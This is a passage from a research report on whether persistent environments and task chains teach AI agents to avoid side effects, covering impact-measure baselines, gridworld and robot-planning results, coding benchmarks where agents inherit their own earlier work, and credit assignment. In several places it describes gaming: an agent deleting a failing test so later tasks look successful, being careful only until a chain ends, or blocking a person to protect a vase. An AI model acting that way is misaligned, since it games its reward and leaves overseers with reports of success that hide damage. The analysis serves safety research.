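The baseline describes what would happen without the agent, which may be good or bad. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (2020, posting as Vika) compared it to a world in which nobody had deployed the agent. Her paper with Orseau assumes that someone supplies the baseline. Supplying one is easy in a toy world with a "stay put" action but much harder in an office. If the agent normally runs the nightly backup, it isn't obvious whether "doing nothing" includes letting the backup lapse.

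When the comparison begins also matters. Some methods compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so these methods give the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore start the baseline at the beginning of the task, when the door is still closed.

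In a task chain, restarting the baseline with every task would bring the same problem back. Invoices deleted yesterday would already be missing from today's baseline, so the agent would have no reason to restore them. Setting the baseline at the beginning of the chain avoids this but can reward the agent for undoing useful work. For example, an agent might get its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, because the vase would have fallen off the end and broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, so that putting it back loses reward.

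### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these bonuses in gridworlds, simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it, and the agent interferes if it pushes the dish off the belt. In the vase world, the shortest path runs through a vase. In the box world, the agent pushes a box into a corner if it takes the quickest route, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The coin worlds have two or three boxes and the same number of coins, which disappear when the agent collects them.

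The table gives the average number of harmful events per attempt after training, where a harmful event is an interference in the sushi world and a side effect in the others.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
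| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus prevented damage only in the vase world, the one world where the agent could finish without an irreversible act. It caused no interference in the sushi world, but only because the agent can't get back to the starting state there whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't affect its choices. A DeepMind blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, reports that two other penalties measured from the starting state caused interference in the same world.

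Adding the baseline stopped the interference without increasing side effects. But the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, and a shared drive has far more states than that. The neural network, which estimates the value of future tasks, handled larger problems but was less reliable. With three boxes, it still left about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without a bonus.

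These agents received the bonus directly and never had to do a second task. The results therefore support only the claim that an agent will avoid damage if its reward reflects the value of later tasks accurately enough. Other experiments have coding agents start from their own earlier work, and test whether real later tasks produce a measurable loss.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The proof about interference covers only deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of random environments with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%.

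The baseline can fail here if the training algorithm simulates chance events independently in the real room and the reference room. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both rooms with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent blocks the doorway, the vase is certain to survive in the real room and has a 90% chance in the reference room, so the probability rises to 0.90. If we ignore discounting, the agent earns more reward by blocking the person, which is the interference that the baseline was supposed to prevent.

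Krakovna and colleagues propose using the same random outcome in both rooms, so that the person either comes in or stays away in both. Doing nothing and blocking the doorway then both score 0.90, which removes the incentive to block it. They say it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

A training environment is a simulation, so its designers can reuse the same random numbers in two runs. If language models play the agent's colleagues, that might not be enough to produce the same events in both. A colleague who gets an email from the agent in only one run may behave differently for the rest of the day, even with the same random numbers.

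### Tasks that somebody wrote

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, generalise the theory. In their version, the agent begins with an imperfect idea of its objective, and a person reveals the true objective later. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue whatever objective the person might reveal. If the chance of learning the true objective is the same $p$ at every step, the agent should act as if the reward for a state were

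$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

The first average is of the state's immediate reward across all the possible objectives. The second is of the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from that state once it knew the true objective. The uniform goals in Krakovna's paper are approximately a special case. Turner and colleagues admit that the range of possible objectives is hard to specify, and call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

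An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests how much the range of later objectives matters. They trained an agent with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue 20 random goals. In one gridworld the side effect was pushing a box into a corner, and in another it was bumping into a person. When the test objective penalised the side effect, this agent scored far higher than an ordinary one in both worlds. They then tested both agents on 1,000 random objectives. The penalised agent did better on 78% of them in the box world but on only 49% in the world with the person.

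It isn't clear why the two worlds differ. Perhaps pushing a box into a corner rules out many later states, while bumping into someone rules out very few. If so, a harm can matter a great deal to people but make almost no difference to later tasks chosen at random.

A real task chain is narrower still, because it contains only tasks that somebody wrote or generated and knew how to grade. A chain about website updates and customer emails gives no weight to the invoices, whereas a uniform spread over all goals gives at least a little weight to every file on the drive. The chain also includes only a few of the tasks it could have, so the agent may not be penalized even for deleting something that other chains would need.

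### The chance that a later task meets the damage

Suppose 1% of tasks need the deleted invoice folder, and 20 tasks follow the deletion. If the trainer draws tasks independently, the chance that at least one of them needs the folder is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. In the other 82% of chains, the agent gets the same later rewards as if it had kept the folder.

The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

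| Share of tasks that need the folder | 5 later tasks | 20 later tasks | 100 later tasks | 500 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

If 1% of later tasks use the damaged folder, it takes 69 later tasks to reach an even chance that at least one depends on it, and about 300 to reach a 95% chance. Writing more tasks that use the folder probably takes fewer resources than running chains that long. In a 20-task chain, raising the share from 1% to 5% increases the chance by more than making the chain three times as long would.

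The 18% applies only if the deletion happens before all 20 of those tasks. If the deletion is equally likely to happen in any task of a 21-task chain, the average chance is about 9%.

Similar tasks also tend to cluster, which lowers the chance further. Suppose one chain in five is about accounting and 5% of its tasks need the folder, while no tasks in the other chains do. The overall share is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 20 later tasks needs the folder falls from 18% to 13%. When the loss does matter, it is more likely to affect several tasks.

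These figures are for a single deletion, and persistence seems more effective at discouraging a general habit of carelessness. If an agent deletes ten folders, each needed by a different 1% of tasks, it has an 88% chance of needing at least one of them within 20 tasks. Training may therefore discourage indiscriminate deletion long before it teaches the agent to protect any particular folder.

Even when later tasks depend on what was damaged, the careful policy earns more only if the expected later loss exceeds what the agent gained by causing the damage. Suppose 1% of later tasks need the deleted folder, and each of those fails and loses a reward of 1. Over 20 later tasks, the expected loss is 0.2. If deleting the folder raised the agent's chance of passing the disk-space task from 70% to 95%, it gained 0.25, so the careless policy earns more over the whole chain. If 5% of later tasks need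 the folder, the expected loss is 1.0, and the careful policy earns much more. This assumes that training gives later rewards full weight and connects them to the deletion, which is a separate problem.

### Robots that plan for the next task

Research on household robots shows how an agent can benefit from planning for later tasks that depend on the state it leaves behind. In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) gave a simulated robot one task at a time in an environment that did not reset. Ordinary planning software looks for the way to finish the current task with the least effort. Their planner instead looks for the final state that minimizes the effort of reaching it plus the expected effort of one further task starting from it.

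In one example, the robot has to move block A to a red area, then block B to a blue area, then block C to a green area, without knowing the later tasks in advance. Block F is in the way of the first task. The ordinary planner puts F in the nearby blue area, then has to move it again because the second task needs that space. The anticipatory planner carries F a little further, to an area that no task uses. Its total cost is 2,052, compared with 2,166 for the ordinary planner.

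The robot doesn't have time to calculate the expected cost of every possible next task while it is working, so a neural network estimates it. Dhakal and colleagues trained the network on solved tasks from 250 simulated environments and tested the planner on 32,000 tasks in all. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extended the method to simulated homes and a restaurant. The table gives the average cost per task, which depends largely on how far the robot travels. The last column gives the results when the robot also had time to rearrange the environment before its first task.

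| Environment | Ordinary planning | Anticipatory planning | Anticipatory planning after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 10 tasks in a row | 827.8 | 785.1 (5% less) | 735.9 (11% less) |
| Homes, 20 tasks in a row | 260.1 | 246.1 (5% less) | 154.5 (41% less) |
| Restaurant, 40 tasks in a row | 1,139.1 | 780.6 (31% less) | 654.7 (43% less) |

Planning ahead saved far more in the restaurant than in the homes, probably because the restaurant tasks depend more on one another. In the homes, the robot only moves objects, but in the restaurant it also cleans and serves, so a dirty knife or an empty jar can slow many later tasks.

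These savings are probably close to the most that later tasks can do to make a robot careful. The software plans for the next task by design, so the robot doesn't have to learn from a drop in reward that its earlier choices mattered. The network also trained on the kinds of task that came up in testing. Each block environment had only 20 to 25 possible tasks, so a badly placed block was likely to get in the way soon. And the experiments measure inconvenience to the robot, since a misplaced block slows its next job but doesn't hurt anyone.

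### Damage that later tasks miss

Some damage affects nothing that any task uses. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of an agent that breaks vases on the other side of the planet. The loss would not change a calculation of what the agent can still achieve. On the shared drive, the equivalent might be deleting an employee's personal photos. If no task needs them, the chance of a penalty is zero, no matter how long the chain of tasks is.

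Designers can reduce this problem with broad tasks. Closing a month's accounts, for example, involves invoices, payments, contact details and templates, so it would expose damage to any of them without a separate check for each. But it wouldn't expose the loss of the photos, because the firm's work doesn't depend on them.

Other damage surfaces only after the chain has ended. For example, an agent might turn off the nightly backup to save space. If the drive fails eight months later, an agent trained on a one-month chain will already have received full reward. A longer chain would catch this case, but in any chain, few tasks are left to reveal damage done near the end. An agent that could tell when a chain was about to end might learn to be careful only until the last few tasks.

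Ending chains at random would remove that cue. If every task has a 5% chance of being the last, chains average 20 tasks, and at any point the agent can expect an average of 19 more. Damage that affects 1% of tasks then has about a 16% chance of affecting a later task, no matter when in the chain the damage occurs.

Someone else may also repair the damage before the agent meets it. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) studied a simulated restaurant where a robot cook, server and cleaner share a kitchen and only the cleaner can wash dishes. When the cleaner worked alone, planning for its own future tasks reduced its costs by only 1%, and it left a dirty bowl on the nearest counter. The bowl caused trouble only when the cook needed it. When the planner accounted for every robot's future tasks, the cleaner washed the bowl first. With all three robots present, this "courteous"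 planning reduced costs by 20.5% compared with planning without foresight, and by 6.7% compared with each robot planning only for its own tasks.

The advantage of courteous planning depended on the time penalty for calling for help. A robot that couldn't fix something itself could call on an idle robot, and Talukder and colleagues varied the penalty for each call. With no penalty, courteous planning did no better than selfish planning, averaging 246 seconds per task compared with 244. With a penalty of 300 seconds per call, the courteous planner averaged 352 seconds and the selfish one 399.

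A bookkeeper may likewise spend a weekend rebuilding the damaged invoice folder from paper copies. The agent's next invoice task then succeeds, and its reward stays high because the reward doesn't account for the bookkeeper's work. To make the agent careful, the environment would have to reduce its reward when other people repair damage it caused, so somebody would have to notice the repair and record who made it necessary.

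Damage is most troublesome when it makes later tasks easier. If the next task is to free up more space, an agent that has already deleted the invoices may have nothing left to do. If an agent deletes a test that keeps failing, every later coding task can look successful. In these cases, a persistent environment rewards the agent for the damage, and the reward grows as the chain of tasks gets longer.

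The baseline comparison from Krakovna and colleagues would remove this gain, at least in a deterministic environment. The slower of the two simulated agents sets the value of a future task, so the real agent earns nothing extra for making that task easier than it would have been by default. The rule would also remove the reward for useful preparation. A cleaner that washed the bowl for the cook would earn no more than one that left it dirty, because the bowl would have been dirty by default.

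## Experiments in which agents inherit their own earlier work

If an agent damages something that a later task needs, it loses reward only if it then scores worse on that task. Several experiments from 2026 measure this loss by having agents continue from code, mailboxes or research files that they changed in earlier tasks. These experiments evaluate agents but don't train them on the consequences they inherit, so they can show how much reward an agent would lose because of its earlier mistakes, but not whether losing it would make the agent more careful.

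### Telling damage from difficulty

Suppose an agent does four tasks in a row on the shared drive. It frees up space, renames some folders, writes to a supplier and then adds up last year's sales by region. It succeeds 90% of the time on each of the first three tasks and 40% on the sales task. The deleted invoices might explain the drop, or the sales task might be so hard that the agent would fail just as often on an intact drive.

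Running the sales task from two starting points can separate these explanations. The agent starts either from the drive as it left it or from a drive on which somebody else did the earlier tasks properly. The task, model, time limit and grader stay the same. This report calls the method paired histories. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time on its own drive and 42% of the time on the reference drive, the task is hard. If it succeeds 85% of the time on the reference drive, its earlier work explains most of the failures.

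For each later task, let $Y^A$ be 1 if the agent succeeds from its own earlier work and 0 if it fails, and let $Y^D$ be the same for the run from reference work. The effect of building on its own work is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y^A - Y^D]$$

With success rates of 40% and 85%, $\Delta$ is −0.45, so the agent's own history reduces its successes by 45 per 100 tasks. The difference has to be averaged over many pairs of runs to be informative, because a language-model agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, even when both start from identical files.

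Comparing paired histories still doesn't separate damaged work from unfinished work. If the agent never renamed the folders, a later task that relies on the new names may fail even though nothing is lost. A third run, starting from a drive on which nobody had attempted the earlier tasks, would help separate the two. An agent that does worse on its own drive than on the untouched one has probably damaged something. None of the experiments below includes such a run.

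### Paired histories in real software projects

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, applied this method to code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of maintenance work from 50 Python projects. Each sequence has three events, such as a bug fix followed by two new features, which the projects' developers really carried out in that order. An agent meets them as follows:

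1. At the first event, both runs start from the same original code.
2. At the second event, one run starts from code containing the developers' solution to the first event, and the other starts from code containing the agent's own attempt.
3. At the third event, one run builds on the developers' solutions to both earlier events, and the other builds on the agent's own two attempts.

The agent begins every event in a new session, so only the code carries over. It never sees the tests that grade its work. Pan and colleagues applied the developers' solutions in order and kept a sequence only if all earlier tests still passed, apart from tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause must be something the agent did or failed to do.

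The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two language models. One of the ten combinations had results for only 98 sequences, which left 1,996 pairs of later events in total.

In all ten combinations, agents solved the new task less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The average success rate was 40.0% from their own code and 45.6% from the developers', a gap of 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). At the first event, where the code was identical, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-code runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also grew from 4.0 points at the second event to 7.2 at the third.

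Pan and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, requiring the agent to solve the new task and leave all earlier tests passing. The gap grew to 14.0 points. The table divides the pairs by whether the agent's inherited code already failed an earlier test. The success rates use the stricter standard, and the last column gives the gap for the new task alone.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Gap | Gap on the new task alone |
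|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

About two-thirds of the inherited repositories already failed an earlier test, and the whole 14-point gap comes from them. When the inherited code passed every earlier test, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. Earlier changes sometimes solve part of a later task, which might have hidden a disadvantage of inheriting their own code, so Pan and colleagues removed the tasks that were already solved, along with a few they couldn't check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Any hidden disadvantage is therefore probably smaller than half a point, at least for behaviour that the tests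 cover.

### Unfinished work and broken work

Many of these inherited failures come from tasks the agent never solved, rather than from side effects. If the code fails an earlier test at the second event, the agent had failed the first task. Agents solved about 43% of first tasks, so more than half of second events would begin with a failure even if no agent ever broke working code. In 28% of all inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the preceding event.

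Persistence matters when an agent finishes its task and gets full reward but breaks something else. Training already discourages leaving a task unfinished without persistence, because the agent immediately misses out on the reward.

The runs that began from the developers' code measure that behaviour more cleanly, because every earlier test passes at the start. Agents solved 45.6% of the new tasks in these runs, but only 33.6% without breaking an earlier test. About a quarter of the runs that solved the new task (about 12% of all these runs) therefore broke something that had worked before. A grader that ran only the new task's tests would give full reward even to those that broke something.

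Pan and colleagues give an example of how a mistake can spread in a library for reading code changes. They asked an agent to add a function that reads its input from a string. The agent split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. At the next event, the agent had to make another part of the library accept strings. When it worked from the developers' code, it kept the line endings and passed, but when it worked from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed. Persistence would reduce the agent's reward here, although the original mistake had already earned no reward.

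In another example, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined some missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the lines that needed them at the time. Both versions passed the tests for that event and the next one. But code the project added later relied on the shared definitions, and at the third event 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because those names didn't exist.

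The scheduling example also shows a bias in the method. The project's developers wrote the later code to fit their own version of the library, but someone adding it to the agent's version would presumably have noticed the missing names and written it differently. Some hidden tests also require the names the developers chose, and 26% of inherited failures involve missing names or mismatched function inputs. Pan and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by looking only at inherited code that ran but gave wrong answers. Agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often, so mismatched names don't fully explain the drop.

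### How much of the gap reaches the later reward

The score on the later task alone falls by 5.6 points, but success falls by 14.0 points when earlier behaviour must also survive. A grader that tests only the later task would therefore detect just 40% of the 14.0-point drop. The other 60% comes from cases where the agent solves the later task but earlier tests fail.

Part of the 14.0-point loss comes from how Pan and colleagues define success. If an earlier test already fails and nobody asks the agent to fix it, the agent will usually fail the stricter standard however well it does the new task. But persistence was supposed to make old damage hurt the agent's performance on later tasks, without anyone writing a separate check for that damage. On that assumption, the relevant loss is 5.6 points, and the rest reflects damage that can stay in the code while the agent keeps earning reward.

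A small loss per task can matter if enough tasks follow. Inherited failures reduce success on the next task by 7.6 percentage points on average, or 0.076 in expected reward if each solved task gives a reward of 1. Suppose a shortcut leaves an old test failing but raises the agent's chance of passing the current task by 10 percentage points. The shortcut increases total expected reward if one task follows, since the agent gains 0.10 and loses 0.076, but decreases it if two tasks follow, since the loss grows to about 0.15. This estimate is rough because many of the inherited failures were unfinished tasks.

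Sequences of three events also leave little time for problems to appear. The gap grew between the second and third events, which suggests that longer chains would show a larger loss. Pan and colleagues studied only Python projects, and they ran each starting point once per event, so their averages are more reliable than any single comparison.

### Longer software projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer projects. It grouped the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as support for a new library. Each project has 9 to 23 milestones, some of which depend on others. When an agent finishes a milestone, the software copies the agent's code to a separate container for grading and unlocks the milestones that depend on the finished one. The agent continues working in the same repository.

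The score for a milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision falls as it breaks tests that should have continued to pass:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and more than 6,000 tests of existing behaviour. For example, an agent that passes 15 of the new tests and breaks nothing scores 94%. If it also breaks 30 of the existing tests, less than 1% of them, its score falls to 50%.

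Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's own correct code. In continuous work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.03%. Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share of milestones with every test passing, at 13.37%. The drop was largest in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher.

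The difficulty of the milestones can't explain the gap, because the same milestones appear in both settings. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding required features at a fairly steady rate as a project progressed, while precision levelled off as broken behaviour accumulated. A test that stays broken probably also lowers precision at every later milestone, so one mistake can count many times. As in SWE-Maintain, part of the drop may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from new tasks becoming harder.

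Deng and colleagues also traced every test that stopped passing in Claude Opus 4.6's projects, following the chain of events until the agent repaired the failure or the project ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the events in these chains by their original cause. It labeled about 57% as logic errors, where the agent worked on the right part of the code but made a mistake. The other categories were missing components and unnecessary edits that broke existing functions. Only the unnecessary edits clearly fit the definition of a side effect.

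The experiment separates the effects of an agent's history from the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't separate the effects of inherited code from those of a long working session. In continuous work, the agent also keeps its conversation, which the software shortens or summarises when it gets too long. An agent might therefore break a feature because its earlier code was poor, or because a summary left out a requirement. Around the middle of a project, agents working continuously typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones in isolation, apparently because they already knew the code, but their effort rose later as errors accumulated. Pan and colleagues avoid confounding inherited code with a long session by starting a new session for each event.

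### Code that gets messier

Some damage breaks no tests but makes code harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements change. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for matching text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. The agent keeps its files from one checkpoint to the next, but not its conversation.

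Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has concentrated in a few complicated functions. They first give each function a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{number of independent paths} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 independent paths. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a weight of 200 and the small ones have a combined weight of 160, so erosion is 56%.

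Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and found that erosion rose in 53% of them, by smaller amounts. Agents told to avoid wasteful code started with better code, but in most cases it still deteriorated as they extended it.

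No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed the tests for the newest requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at nearly half of those it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. In SWE-Maintain, when agents solved a new task starting from their own code, an earlier test also failed about half the time.

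Agents also solved fewer checkpoints as the problems went on, and the average cost per checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its starting level. The code got messier as the agents did worse, but the results don't show that one caused the other. Later checkpoints may require more difficult features, and Orlanski and colleagues didn't run them from good reference code.

SWE-Maintain gives some reason to doubt this. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and found that none clearly predicted failure on the next task. They used different measures and much shorter sequences, and only 36 of the pairs they examined were failures of this kind, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, an agent trained on chains of three tasks might lose very little reward for writing untidy code, even if a human developer would need days to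 clean it up a year later.

### Task chains in an email application

There is less evidence from office work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes chains of one, three, five and ten steps in an imitation of Gmail. In one chain, the agent creates a label, renames it and then applies it to a particular email. Each step depends on something the previous steps left behind. A program checks the application's data after every step, and a chain succeeds only if every step passes.

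Under this rule, success rates fall as chains get longer even if the agent never damages anything. The table compares the reported rates, each from 30 chains, with the rates expected from each model's single-step success rate if all steps were equally hard and failures were independent.

| Model | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reported | 70% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
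| DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted | | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reported | 60% | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, predicted | | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reported | 47% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, predicted | | 10% | 2% | Under 1% |

The reported rates are close to the predictions or above them, so they provide no evidence that earlier actions made later steps harder. They don't rule it out either, because some chains may consist of easier steps than others. In a contacts application from the same study, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 75% of single-step tasks but 91% of three-step chains, which would be very unlikely if the steps were equally hard.

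The agent's conversation also continues through the whole chain. The study attributes much of the decline to the growing record of earlier actions, which eventually has to be shortened to fit the model's context limit. The success rule doesn't capture most damage, because the chain fails as soon as the agent fails one step, and nothing it ruins afterwards can lower the result.

The study trained one model, Qwen3-8B, for these chains, using successful runs by stronger models. Before training, the model passed no chain longer than one step. Afterwards, it passed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Because it learned by imitation, it never received a lower reward when one of its own earlier actions spoiled a later step. The result is evidence that training can improve performance on chains, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to be careful when the damage it causes persists.

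### When earlier work helps

Inherited files can also make later tasks easier. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent on series of three to five machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One version kept its conversation, files and code throughout a series, while the other started every problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The problems within a series were related but had different data or targets, so an agent could reuse its methods but couldn't submit an old answer.

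Qin and colleagues measured how quickly agents found good solutions by averaging the best score so far over the whole time limit. For example, an agent that finds a 75-point solution 10 minutes into a 30-minute limit gets 50, while one that takes 20 minutes to find it gets 25. Agents that kept their earlier work did better on this measure for all five models, by 3.0 to 21.3 points.

Kimi K3 gained the most, reaching its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with earlier work. Its final solutions averaged about 73 points without earlier work, so a head start of that length would add about 22 points and could explain the whole gain. Final scores changed much less, from 0.9 points worse for Claude Opus 5 to 7.6 points better for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the five models, the advantage from earlier work was 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and 1.2 points at the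 end.

Earlier work sometimes misled the agents. In one case, detailed notes from previous problems led Sonnet 4.6 to persist with a weaker type of forecasting model. Qin and colleagues also removed everything except notes, giving some agents notes from related problems and others notes from unrelated ones. For three of the four models tested, the related notes improved the first solution but made the search for good solutions less efficient. The main comparison can't show whether conversation, files or code produced the benefit, because the agent kept all of them. For most models, Qin and colleagues also ran each series only once per version.

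Persistent and reset runs differ in whether the agent inherits any earlier work at all, so comparing them can let useful leftovers hide harmful ones. If reusable code raises later reward by 0.10 and a damaged data file lowers it by 0.04, the persistent agent still scores 0.06 more than the reset agent, and the comparison doesn't reveal the damage. With paired histories, the reference run could have the same reusable code and an intact file, and the run with the agent's own history would then score 0.04 lower.

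The research problems also gave the agents few ways to harm their own later work. Each new problem came with its own data, so an agent that had deleted its old results could still complete it. A series like this rewards agents for keeping useful tools but gives them little reason to protect files that belong to anyone else.

### Beyond code

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where damage is unusually easy to see because developers write tests of how a program should behave. Those tests reveal when an agent has broken something outside its current task. An average milestone in SWE-Milestone has 6,218 tests of existing behaviour, whereas a firm's shared drive usually has no test that would fail if last year's invoices disappeared. Even in code, Pan and colleagues point out that hidden tests cover only part of what a program should do.

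Paired histories would still work on a shared drive, because they require only a score for the later task. But without tests of earlier work, an experimenter would see only the damage that lowers that score. In SWE-Maintain, the experimenter would have found the 5.6-point gap and missed the rest of the 14.0 points. Finding more would require searching for damage directly, for example with probe tasks or checks of what the agent was authorised to change.

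Reference work is also much harder to obtain outside code. Open-source projects already contain the developers' solutions, which Pan and colleagues could apply in order. For a chain of 20 office tasks, someone would have to do the first 19 well by hand and save the drive after each one. Using a stronger agent's work as the reference would take less effort, but any mistake that both agents made would not show up in the comparison. If both agents had deleted the invoices, the sales task would fail equally often in both runs, and $\Delta$ would be zero.

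## Whether lost reward later changes the behaviour that caused it

Suppose the agent later fails a task that needs the deleted invoices. Training has to connect that failure to the deletion, even though the agent may have taken hundreds of other actions in between, most of them harmless. This credit assignment is harder in a persistent environment because the deletion and the lost reward usually fall in different tasks.

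### Three ways to add up reward

In a chain of three tasks, an agent might have to free up disk space, write to a supplier and then add up last year's sales. An agent that deletes the invoice folder scores 1, 1 and 0. An agent that sorts through the drive file by file sometimes runs out of time and averages 0.9 on the clean-up, but scores 1 on both later tasks.

Usually, each task is its own episode. The deletion then gets credit only for the clean-up, where it scores 1 and careful sorting scores 0.9, so training favours deletion. The 0 on the sales task is credited only to what the agent did during that task. This is still true if the drive isn't reset between tasks, because the two tasks are still separate episodes.

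The trainer could instead treat the whole chain as one episode. The chain with the deletion would then earn a reward of 2, compared with 2.9 for the chain with careful sorting.

A third option keeps the tasks separate but adds an estimate of future reward to the score for each one. A critic, like the one Darwin Mobile Agent used to predict reward, makes this estimate from the situation at the end of the task. Suppose it predicts 2 for the two remaining tasks if the drive is intact and 1 if the invoices are gone. The deletion then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and careful sorting scores 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, the same totals as before. The agent also gets this credit when each task ends, rather than at the end of the chain.

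This works only if the critic can tell the two drives apart. If it predicts 1.5 for both, the deletion comes out ahead again.

| How training adds up reward | Deleting the folder | Sorting carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 1 | 0.9 |
| The whole chain together | 2 | 2.9 |
| Each task plus an accurate estimate | 2 | 2.9 |
| Each task plus an estimate that misses the damage | 2.5 | 2.4 |

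A critic could easily miss the damage. If its only input is the agent's conversation, and the agent never opened the folder before deleting it, nothing in the text distinguishes last year's invoices from duplicates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves a general version of this point. In its example, a hidden coin flip decides what the agent does, the visible text is always the same, and the reward is always 1. This record fits both a world where the action raises expected reward by a half and one where it lowers it by a half. No method that uses only the text, the action and the reward can tell which world produced the record, however much data it collects.

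### How a group baseline hides damage

Many training methods use a group baseline in place of a critic. An attempt's reward minus this average is its advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the actions in that attempt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPO*, a method for training agents to summarise their own progress, give the usual formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

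Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $N$ is the number of attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different tasks on the same scale, though some methods leave this step out.

Now suppose the trainer keeps the comparison fair by starting every attempt at the sales task from one snapshot of the agent's drive:

1. On Monday the agent deletes the invoices and gets full reward for freeing up space.
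2. The trainer saves a snapshot of the drive.
3. On Tuesday eight attempts at the sales task start from this snapshot.
4. None of them can find the invoices, so all eight score 0.
5. The average is 0, and each score minus the average is also 0.
6. Every advantage is 0, so the update changes nothing.

The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The agent has faced the consequences of its mistake eight times without learning from them.

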